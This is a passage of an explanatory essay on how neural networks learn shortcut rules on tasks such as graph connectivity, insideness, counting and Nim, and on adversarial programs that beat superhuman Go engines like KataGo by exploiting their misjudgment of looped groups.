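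The proofs apply only to the simplified network, and the evidence for ordinary transformers comes from experiments on small graphs. The remedy also requires the developers to have already solved the task, because computing a graph's diameter involves working out which points are connected.

### One ring or two, with and without intermediate steps

Random graphs contain many cues that a network can use instead of connectivity. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to decide whether two marked points were connected in random graphs with 24 points and 24 links. It reached more than 80 percent accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but they found evidence that it relied on shortcuts such as the number of links at each point.

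They therefore designed the cycle task to remove those cues. Each graph is either one ring of $2n$ points or two rings of $n$ points. The marked points are on opposite sides of the single ring or in different rings. Every point has two links in both cases, so counting links does not distinguish them.

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million weights. The training needed to reach 95 percent accuracy grew roughly exponentially with $n$. Once $n$ reached seven, which means graphs of 14 points, the smallest model failed even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new graphs in each. It probably didn't fail because it had too few layers, since Ye and colleagues' networks followed nine links with only two layers, although they received the graph in a more convenient form.

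Abbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's globality degree, which is how much of the input a network needs to get usable evidence about the answer. Their definition, unlike the one for image patches in *Chain-of-Sketch*, assumes that the network already has a count of each kind of token, because attention can easily compute these counts. The token counts do not help with the cycle task, which still has a globality degree of at least $n$.

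On this measure, the parity of a whole string is easy, because the number of 1s determines it and the degree is therefore as low as possible. The degree is high when the answer is the parity of $k$ particular bits and $k$ is at most half the length of the string. Neither the number of 1s in the string nor any $k-1$ of the relevant bits then gives any information about the answer. Transformers' trouble with the parity of a whole string therefore needs another explanation, such as the sensitivity that Hahn and Rofin studied.

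Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do even slightly better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. They prove, under technical assumptions, that training fails for a version of the task where the input is either one ring of $3n$ points or three rings of $n$ points each. For most other tasks, the evidence for the conjecture is experimental.

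Intermediate text, which Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad, can remove the barrier, but only if training specifies what to write. If training rewards only the final answer, their proof of failure still applies, however much the model can write. In a second design, they trained the model to start at one marked point, follow the links and list each point it passed. If it returned to the start without reaching the other marked point, the answer was "not connected". Each new point in the list depends on only a few tokens, which gives this version a degree of three. The model learned this version easily, even as $n$ grew.

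Two papers from 2026 support this result. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a transformer can learn the search rule by training on single steps of a search, including steps back out of dead ends. On 64,325 such steps from 300 random graphs with cycles, the error fell at the predicted rate. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if a model's accuracy on a task is higher than any shallow circuit could achieve, the difference must come from the content of its chain of thought. Its experiments on small transformers and open-weight reasoning models fit the theorem.

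However, a model that learned to write down the steps did not learn a rule that works for any number of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 points that always required six steps. The marked points were either six links apart on a single ring, or in separate rings of six and 18 points, with the search starting in the smaller ring. The test graphs also had 24 points and 24 links, but required 12 steps. The model was perfect on graphs like those in training but failed on the test graphs, because it had learned the number of steps as well as how to take each one.

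A third design fixed this by hiding everything from the model except the question and the latest point in the list. The researchers also renumbered the positions in the text so that every step had the same format. The model could then learn only how to get from one point to the next, and it generalized from six steps to 12. The same method let models trained on the parity of up to 30 bits handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained to add numbers of up to ten digits handle 18. Performance still broke down at longer lengths. The model also did not learn to ignore the earlier steps, since the researchers built that into the design.

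### Inside or outside a closed curve

*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* gives a second construction besides the one that counts how often a line crosses the curve. It colors the outside of the curve, starting from the border of the picture. Let $X$ be 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, and let $B_t$ be 1 at every pixel known to be outside after $t$ steps. Then

$$B_{t+1} = \text{Expand}(B_t) \times (1 - X)$$

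where Expand adds the neighbors of every outside pixel, and the multiplication removes any that lie on the curve. When nothing changes any more, the uncolored pixels are the curve and its inside. A recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, can do this with a single 3x3 filter for pictures of any size.

The researchers then examined what networks learned from examples. They generated three families of curves, named Polar, Spiral and Digs, with 95,000 training pictures of 42 by 42 pixels for each family. They tried several thousand networks per family and counted a picture as correct only if the network labeled every pixel off the curve correctly.

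Some networks, including one-layer recurrent networks and networks built to count crossings, could not fit even their training pictures, although the researchers had proved that suitable weights exist for both of these designs. Other networks, including two-layer recurrent networks and U-Net, a standard design for medical images, scored close to 100 percent on new curves from the family they had trained on but failed on other families. Networks trained on both Polar and Spiral curves still failed on Digs, and adding a second family to the training data sometimes lowered accuracy.

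The researchers also found that some parts of one convolutional network responded most strongly to parallel lines close together, and others to the gap in the middle of a spiral. These features helped identify the inside of the training curves, but they are not part of a general method. The two-layer recurrent network had learned to spread color from the border, but it also spread color from both sides of the curve, which gives no way to tell inside from outside.

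Networks trained on smaller pictures learned a much better rule. A large picture takes many coloring steps, and the training signal has to pass back through all of them, which makes recurrent networks hard to train. The researchers generated a fourth family of curves from random walks, in sizes from 8 by 8 to 42 by 42 pixels, and tested the trained networks on the three original families at full size. The best two-layer recurrent networks had trained on 18 by 18 pictures, and the best simpler recurrent networks on 14 by 14. Both got at least 80 percent of the pictures in every family right. Two-layer networks trained on random-walk curves at full size got fewer than 40 percent right on Spiral and Digs, so the improvement came from the smaller size, not the new family of curves.

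Step-by-step images show that the improved network colored inward from the border and stopped at the curve. The network still had not learned an exact rule, since it got some pictures wrong and running it for more than 60 steps did not help.

A transformer can also repeat a step as often as needed if it applies the same layers in a loop. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes looped transformers trained on the connectivity of 8,192 random graphs. They solved harder graphs when run for more loops than in training. The paper guarantees correct answers only for a range of loop counts. The minimum is the number of loops needed to carry information across the graph, and the maximum depends on the number of loops used in training.

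### Counting beyond fifty

Counting seems well suited to repeating one step, since each new item adds one to the total. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks to output a running count of up to 50 identical items and tested them on items 51 to 100.

A network cannot answer "51" if it has never learned what that number means. Chang and Bisk first added the sequence of numbers up to 100 to the training data. Transformers learned to recite the sequence perfectly, but their accuracy at counting past 50 was zero. In a better design, each input began with a number, and the network counted on from there. If the input began with 45, the network counted the first two items as 46 and 47. The networks could then learn every number up to 100 from inputs of at most 50 items.

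The results depended heavily on how the transformer represented each item's position. The table gives accuracy for four-layer transformers on inputs longer than those in training. In the second task, the count wraps around after ten. In the third, the input mixes ten kinds of item and the network counts each kind separately, with no count going above ten.

| Position method | Counting on from a given number | Counting modulo 10 | Separate counts |
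|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Fixed waves (sinusoidal) | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned list for each position | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| Single number | 83.8% | 12.1% | 98.2% |

All but two of the transformers in the table were at least 99 percent accurate at the lengths they had trained on. The other two scored 11.8 percent in the table, which is about the level of guessing, and had the same score at their training lengths. In counting modulo 10, all the items are identical, and an average of identical lists of numbers is the same whatever weights attention gives them. The rotary method changes only those weights, so the network cannot distinguish the first item from the tenth. Adding a marker at the start of the input solved this problem at the training lengths.

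The two methods that succeeded at counting modulo 10 subtracted the first item's position from the current one, which gives the right count because every position holds one item. They also scored 97 and 98 percent on a harder task with several kinds of item, where each count wrapped around after four and subtracting positions would not be enough.

The network using the rotary method scored 98.9 percent at counting on when the test inputs were twice as long as the training inputs, but it failed when Chang and Bisk made them four times as long. They reported the highest scores from any point in training across five runs. Even with this generous selection, no position method worked well on all three tasks.

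Older recurrent networks were far better at counting. A single-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with a more stable memory, generalized perfectly. A single-layer plain recurrent network did too, except that it fell slightly short at keeping separate counts. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect the cause is a simplification that lets these designs process a whole training text in parallel but restricts how they can update their memory from one item to the next.

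### Nim, where perfect play depends on parity

In the experiments described so far, the training data contained the correct answers. A program that learns a game by playing itself must instead discover which positions are good from the results of its games. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether such a program could learn Nim, a game with a known perfect strategy. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the study (Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, 2026).

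Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the size of each heap in binary and leave the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. For example, here are heaps of three, four and five:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
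| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of three leaves one, four and five, which makes every column even. The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd again. The first player can always restore the balance by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit flipped goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. Every column is even on an empty board, so the opponent can never be the one to empty it, and the first player takes the last counter.

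To evaluate a position, a network therefore has to work out the parity of every column, and part of the board alone may give it no evidence about who is winning.

Zhou and Riis trained a program that worked like AlphaZero, the design behind KataGo, using an LSTM network with 128 units. The starting heaps had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger versions added heaps of 11 and 13. The table shows how often the value output correctly identified the winning side. Guessing would be right half the time.

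| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

Learning therefore broke down at seven heaps, where the policy output was also hardly better than random. The program's Elo rating, based on games against its own earlier versions, still rose until about the 420th round of training, even though the program remained close to chance at recognizing good positions.

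Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can win by steering every game toward positions it has learned. The five-heap program gave the right opening move a probability of 97.9 percent. But with heaps of one, three, five, five and nine, it gave a losing move a probability of 97.4 percent. The only winning move was to take seven counters from the heap of nine, and the search tried that move about nine times in more than four million simulations.

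At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves. The three winning moves under the binary rule are taking three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. Zhou and Riis mistakenly list the first as taking seven from the heap of nine. After four million simulations, the program gave the two moves they list correctly final probabilities of 1.15 and 0.65 percent, both below the 2 percent that an even split among the 49 legal moves would give.

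Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks have difficulty representing parity, but Chang and Bisk's results suggest that representation is not the main obstacle. Their one-layer LSTM learned to count modulo 10 perfectly when it was given the correct answer after every item during training. In Nim, the network is told only who won each game, and in early games between weak players the wrong player often wins. Zhou and Riis also mention this problem and cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's accuracy on parity to chance.

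In the first of two control experiments that test the cause more directly, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for every position. On five heaps, the table's policy was about 80 percent accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network's, but its value estimates were only about as accurate as the network's. This suggests that the network had trouble generalizing from one position to another when choosing moves. The experiment did not include seven heaps, so it does not show why learning broke down there.

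In the second control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, which removed parity from the game. The program learned this version within ten rounds of training. However, the best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, which would be easy to learn in any case. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not test enough designs to show that programs like AlphaZero cannot master Nim.

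Later work found that Nim is easier to learn when a network also receives earlier positions. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, argues that limited precision and noise prevent ordinary networks from learning the exact comparisons that parity requires, and proposes giving them several successive positions. In Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, a network that receives only the current position stays near chance, while one that also receives the previous position can learn to restore the balance. The change in one heap is enough to determine which columns are now odd only if the previous position was balanced. A network could therefore learn to keep a winning position without learning to evaluate an arbitrary one.

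### From small networks to large ones

As with BERT's logic puzzles, researchers found most of the proxy rules in these experiments only when they changed something that the correct rule ignores, such as the family of curves or the number of steps. The most successful networks usually learned one short step that they could repeat. In several cases, researchers had to arrange the training to make this happen, by filtering graphs, reducing pictures or hiding earlier text. They could do so because they already knew the correct rule, a guide that developers lack when they don't know which property a system is missing.

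It is hard to predict from these results how large networks will behave. The experiments on counting used at most four layers, and the largest model on the cycle task had 85 million weights. Depth constrains larger models much less. If the $3^L$ rule held for them, five layers would be enough to follow the 198-step chain of stones on a Go board. But Ye and colleagues found that a network needs training examples close to its limit, and ordinary data will contain fewer of these for a deeper network.

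Large language models also start a new task with weights already trained on a great variety of text, rather than with random weights. That text may describe the correct method. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether a model that has learned to repeat a step on some tasks would do the same on a new one. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading language models determined connectivity in small graphs almost perfectly.

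Artificial tasks also differ from ordinary data in how well a network can perform by using a proxy. In the cycle task, a network that does not trace the ring can only guess, whereas most real data contain partial evidence of the property, so a network has less need to learn the property itself. The small experiments cannot show how often networks rely on such evidence in practice, or how much this matters when a system can correct its mistakes in other ways.

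Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, a strong, full-size chess program of the AlphaZero type, on a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning move 20.7 percent. But its value output estimated a 90.3 percent chance of winning after the winning move, and the search switched to that move after examining a few positions. In seven-heap Nim, the policy and value outputs were both close to guessing, and millions of simulations did not make up for that.

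## Superhuman Go programs that lose looped groups

KataGo's search usually corrects its network's mistakes, as Leela Chess Zero's search did with the pawn move. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that made its network and search fail together. They discovered the weakness from the adversary's games rather than starting from a theory about loops.

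### Training a program to beat KataGo

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it. KataGo stayed fixed, so it did not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that needed much less compute to train than KataGo and that lost to players KataGo could beat, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not reveal any particular flaw.

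The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo trains by playing itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves rather than imitate them. Its network started with random weights and had six blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network it faced.

The adversary's search also differed from KataGo's. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the player's own network, which makes sense in self-play because both players are the same. The adversary's search used its own network for its own moves but sampled KataGo's replies from the policy output of KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, which multiplied the computation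 by KataGo's number of visits. They used the first method, with 600 visits per move, for nearly all their results.

A network with random weights loses every game against a strong opponent, so it gets little information about which moves were better. The adversary therefore began training against an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the strongest version, Wang and colleagues increased KataGo's search in steps, from two visits per move to 131,072.

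The first adversary they trained this way won by getting KataGo to pass too early, not by using loops. It took one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but the rules for computer play score the board as it stands, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Some observers suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human customs, but Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off the options for human-style play and that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost. The trick failed once KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

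To block an earlier attack, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and then trained a new adversary. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating a KataGo that played without search by surrounding large groups that had few liberties. Most of those groups were not loops, and this rarely worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on loops. It did not win consistently against deeper search until near 500 million steps, when its traps had become longer.

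Training the final version of the attack took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack took about 14 percent as much computing. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10 percent.

### How a typical game goes

Wang and colleagues analyze one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

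1. White opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 percent, and a strong human in Black's position would also have had a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and let Black dominate the center.
3. From move 74, White used the apparently dead stones to start an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves, Black's stones in the top left came to form a cyclic group around White's small group, while other white stones closed in from outside.
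4. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the loop with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it.
5. After move 189, Black could no longer save the group. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of making up the loss.

For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth several times first. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually.

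The table shows how often the adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

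The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search modelled human opponents as if they played like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, since the adversary did not do well even against some other versions of KataGo.

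The adversary formed loops only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it won only on those boards.

### Why more search is only a partial remedy

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this does not prove that search helps KataGo judge loops. More search also makes the adversary's predictions of KataGo's replies less accurate, and it might make KataGo less likely to form a loop.

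To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, identified the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had searched these positions with 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move in all ten. When the team raised the search to 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight, so more search does improve its judgment of a given position.

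The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. When KataGo used weaker search, its last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand. With ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations a search must consider to reach the capture. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

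In all ten of the adversary's losses that Pelrine examined, KataGo had formed a loop or was one stone short of one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the group at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In some cases, this was because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. The win rates therefore understate how often KataGo gets into danger.

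### Other programs and human players

To test whether the flaw was an accident of KataGo's training, Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

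Human players provided stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The player places a small group where the program will surround it, then surrounds the resulting loop and makes its capture certain before the program defends it. The player must also hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games this way against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo unconnected to the research team, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

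Pelrine had to adapt to a new position each time, so he could not rely on a memorized sequence of moves. His wins therefore show that the weakness covers a broad class of positions, which a person can learn to recognize from examples.

Pelrine even won when the KGS bot started with nine handicap stones on the board, an advantage normally given to the weaker player. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with this advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

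Humans can no longer compete with the best Go programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo in ordinary play. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The handicap gave him an initial lead of about 17 points, by the estimate in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. By contrast, a strong amateur strategy based on loops had worked against an earlier KataGo bot even when the bot started nine stones ahead.

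### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded to the attack in December 2022. David Wu, who created KataGo, selected positions with looped groups from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding variations by hand, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. About 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games then started from one of these positions.

Even this small share was enough to stop the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 with 100,000. It still captured loops, although they now tended to form along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The extra training took about half as much computing as the original attack.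 It also fitted the adversary to the new network, and its win rate against the old version of KataGo fell from 97 to 56 percent.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the same defense would work with more time and examples. Online players had found more kinds of loops, and KataGo's developers had added those too, raising the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on such positions for a year. A newly trained adversary still won 65 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. This adversary almost always built the same shape inside the loop, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that fewer kinds of loops now worked.

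In February 2024, the developers added positions from that attack as well. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which favored larger, oblong loops. It won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. They started from the May 2023 adversary and trained it for 293 more processor-days, less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the network it beat.

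This defense reliably stopped each attack after the developers added examples of that attack, but it did not teach KataGo a rule that covered the next kind of loop. A person who can handle one of these attacks can handle the others, because the same remedy nearly always works.

### The gift attack

One of the adversaries Tseng and colleagues trained did not use loops. They started it from an early version of the original adversary, before that program relied on loops, hoping it would find something new. At 512 visits, it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo.

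The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose a player adds a second stone next to a threatened one, and the opponent captures both with a single stone. The player could often capture that stone in return, but doing so would put the board back exactly as it was before the exchange, so it is illegal under the version of superko used here. The adversary arranges the board so that KataGo gives up two stones this way for no good reason, and then cannot capture the opposing stone in return. The exchange revives one of the adversary's dead groups, which is usually enough to decide the game.

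KataGo's network has the information it would need, since it trained with superko rules and one of its inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids. Wu examined the network's outputs and found that its predictions in these positions hardly depended on which superko rule was in force. In an online comment, Wu suggests that the network overgeneralizes from the many examples in which it could safely ignore the rule. The rule makes no difference in the vast majority of positions, and similar shapes often arise in real games through a different order of moves that makes them harmless.

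Wu also points out that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to correct than mistakes about loops. Tseng and colleagues found that the attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more. After KataGo's developers added examples to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The gift attack makes it less likely that loops are KataGo's only serious weakness. But almost every other effective attack that Tseng and colleagues found used a loop, even when the adversary started from a version that did not use one. This suggests that loops are at least much easier to exploit than any other remaining weaknesses.

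### Nine rounds of attack and defense

If training on known attacks leaves room for new ones, one answer is to automate the cycle of finding attacks and training against them, and repeat it until no new attacks remain. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting with the KataGo network and the adversary from the original study. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the other 82 percent against itself, to preserve its general strength. Once the defender had stopped improving, a new attacker trained against it.

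Every defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier attackers, provided it searched at least 16 positions per move. But the defenders rarely won every game, even though the attackers were very weak players by ordinary standards. The final defender also lost some general strength. The original KataGo network beat it in 66 percent of games with 4,096 visits on each side.

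The attackers kept finding different loops. One built a very large group inside the loop, and others built a small one. The last attacker tended to build a compact diamond of stones, which the defender enclosed in a square. This attacker won 59 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, against the final defender. One of them left many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo formed a long, thin loop. The attacker then threatened to cut a connection in the loop. KataGo could have saved the whole group by capturing some of the exposed stones, but it protected the connection instead. That move filled one of the group's own liberties and left it with only one, which let the attacker capture the whole group. This attacker won 81 percent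 of games at 512 visits, after about 5 percent as much training as the defender.

But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent of games, and the second new attacker won 5 percent. This is the best evidence that repeated training made KataGo harder to exploit, but it does not show that the final defender was safe when searching deeply, because the ninth attacker was still winning against deep search. An attacker's stalled progress is also weak evidence of safety, since the original adversary trained for several hundred processor-days with little success against search before it suddenly improved.

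Part of the difficulty was the computing needed to train the attackers, which over the nine rounds was about 18 times that needed to train the defenders. Tseng and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because it means that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. They suggest that a Go program could become fully robust if researchers found a faster way to generate many different attacks. Nine rounds were too few to tell whether attackers would eventually stop finding new loops.

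### A different kind of network

The non-commercial programs that lost to the original attack all used convolutional networks, and the commercial ones probably did too. So Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that divides its input into pieces and connects them by attention. It had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself. They estimate that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

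The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. ResTNet, a network that mixes convolution with attention, was more robust than a purely convolutional network but still vulnerable. The result is weaker evidence about how well the best transformers could do, because the program had received under 3 percent as much training as the original KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

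The table lists the attacks on the three defenses. The last column gives the computing used to create each attacker, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the computing used to create the program it attacked.

| Program | Attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loops | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
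| KataGo, May 2024 | Loops | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Loops, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Loops, first new attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Loops, second new attacker | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Loops | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

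The last figure is high because the transformer took little compute to train and its attacker built on the original adversary. The additional training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

None of these programs is human-robust, since an amateur could have saved the game in every attack.

### KataGo in 2026

On 23 March 2026, Go Magic published an interview with Wu about KataGo's progress. The interview was edited from a podcast, and the host describes the research on loops as a year or two old, so the conversation may have taken place some time earlier.

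Wu told the host that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong, because its training data contain many more of them. But Wu considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. According to Go Magic, Wu says that races between groups vary in too many ways for anyone to cover them all with examples. The groups may have different numbers of liberties and share some of them, their eyes may be large or small, and three or four groups may be involved at once. A loop adds another variation to each of these cases. Wu therefore expects some combination to still defeat the network, even if it handles most loops well.

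This fits the experiments. KataGo now usually plays correctly when an ordinary opponent stumbles into a looped position, so Wu can fairly report a large improvement. But an adversary needs only one kind of loop that KataGo still misplays, and as of May 2024, Tseng and colleagues could find one with little compute.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released new networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, an online service that analyzes Go games with KataGo, switched to the strongest of them. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not report any test on looped groups, and Wu's interview came out before the release. The vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that attention has solved the problem, but that program was much weaker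 and had not trained on hand-made loops. A comparable test would require training a new adversary against the new networks.

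## Why Go programs misjudge loops

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has given the most detailed explanation of these losses. In a 2023 comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but counts the same liberties several times when a group forms a large loop.

### Counting liberties around a ring

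A convolution passes information only between neighboring points, so a network has to build up a long chain's liberty count step by step. Wu suggests that the network sends running totals along the chain in both directions. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the stones to its east and one from the stones to its west. It then passes a count of four to the west and two to the east. Adding both incoming counts to the stone's own liberty gives the chain's total of five.

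Number the stones along the chain, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that stone $i$ contributes. The report that stone $i$ sends onward at step $t$ is

$$r_t(i) = \ell_i + r_{t-1}(i-1)$$

where all reports start at zero. A mirror-image rule covers the other direction.

In an open line of 12 stones where four have one liberty each, the end stones receive nothing from beyond the line, so the reports stop growing once they have crossed it. After 11 steps, every stone's total is exactly four and stays there.

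Bending the line into a ring with the same four liberties removes the end stones, so the reports never stop growing. After 12 steps, each report has gone around the ring once and includes all four liberties. After 24 steps, it has gone around twice and includes eight. A stone with no liberty of its own then receives eight from each direction, for a total of 16, although the ring has only four. In general, a ring of $n$ stones with $L$ liberties appears to have about $2Lt/n$ after $t$ steps.

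The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of two convolutions, which allows about 80 steps, enough to go almost three times around a ring of 28 stones, such as the edge of an eight-by-eight square.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones or liberties a report already includes. Wu compares the mistake to a common programming error, in which a program explores a set of linked places without recording which ones it has visited. Leaving out the record makes the program shorter and saves memory, and the program still works on branching shapes, but it fails on loops. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are easier because a few layers can take in the whole shape. They are also very common, so the network trains on many examples.

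### Evidence from cutting the loop

The best evidence for Wu's account comes from edited positions. Wu started with positions in which KataGo misjudged a group that looped around some enemy stones, then cut the loop without letting those stones escape. This is possible with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each color occupies one diagonal, so neither color connects through it. After the cut, KataGo judged the position correctly, whether most of the loop's liberties were outside it or shared with the stones inside. Wu says this happened consistently across many positions but gives no counts.

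The essay's author doubted that double counting could fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis. If KataGo handles inside liberties well until the surrounding group closes into a loop, the loop must cause the errors.

Wu also entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three programs that other teams had trained independently. All of them badly misjudged looped groups, so an accident in KataGo's own training can't explain the error.

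These tests show that closing the loop triggers the mistake, but other faulty rules could also fail on loops. Wu did not look for running totals inside the network. Wu estimates a more than 70 percent chance that the main cause is the combination of convolution and a shortage of examples, though some details of the account may be wrong.

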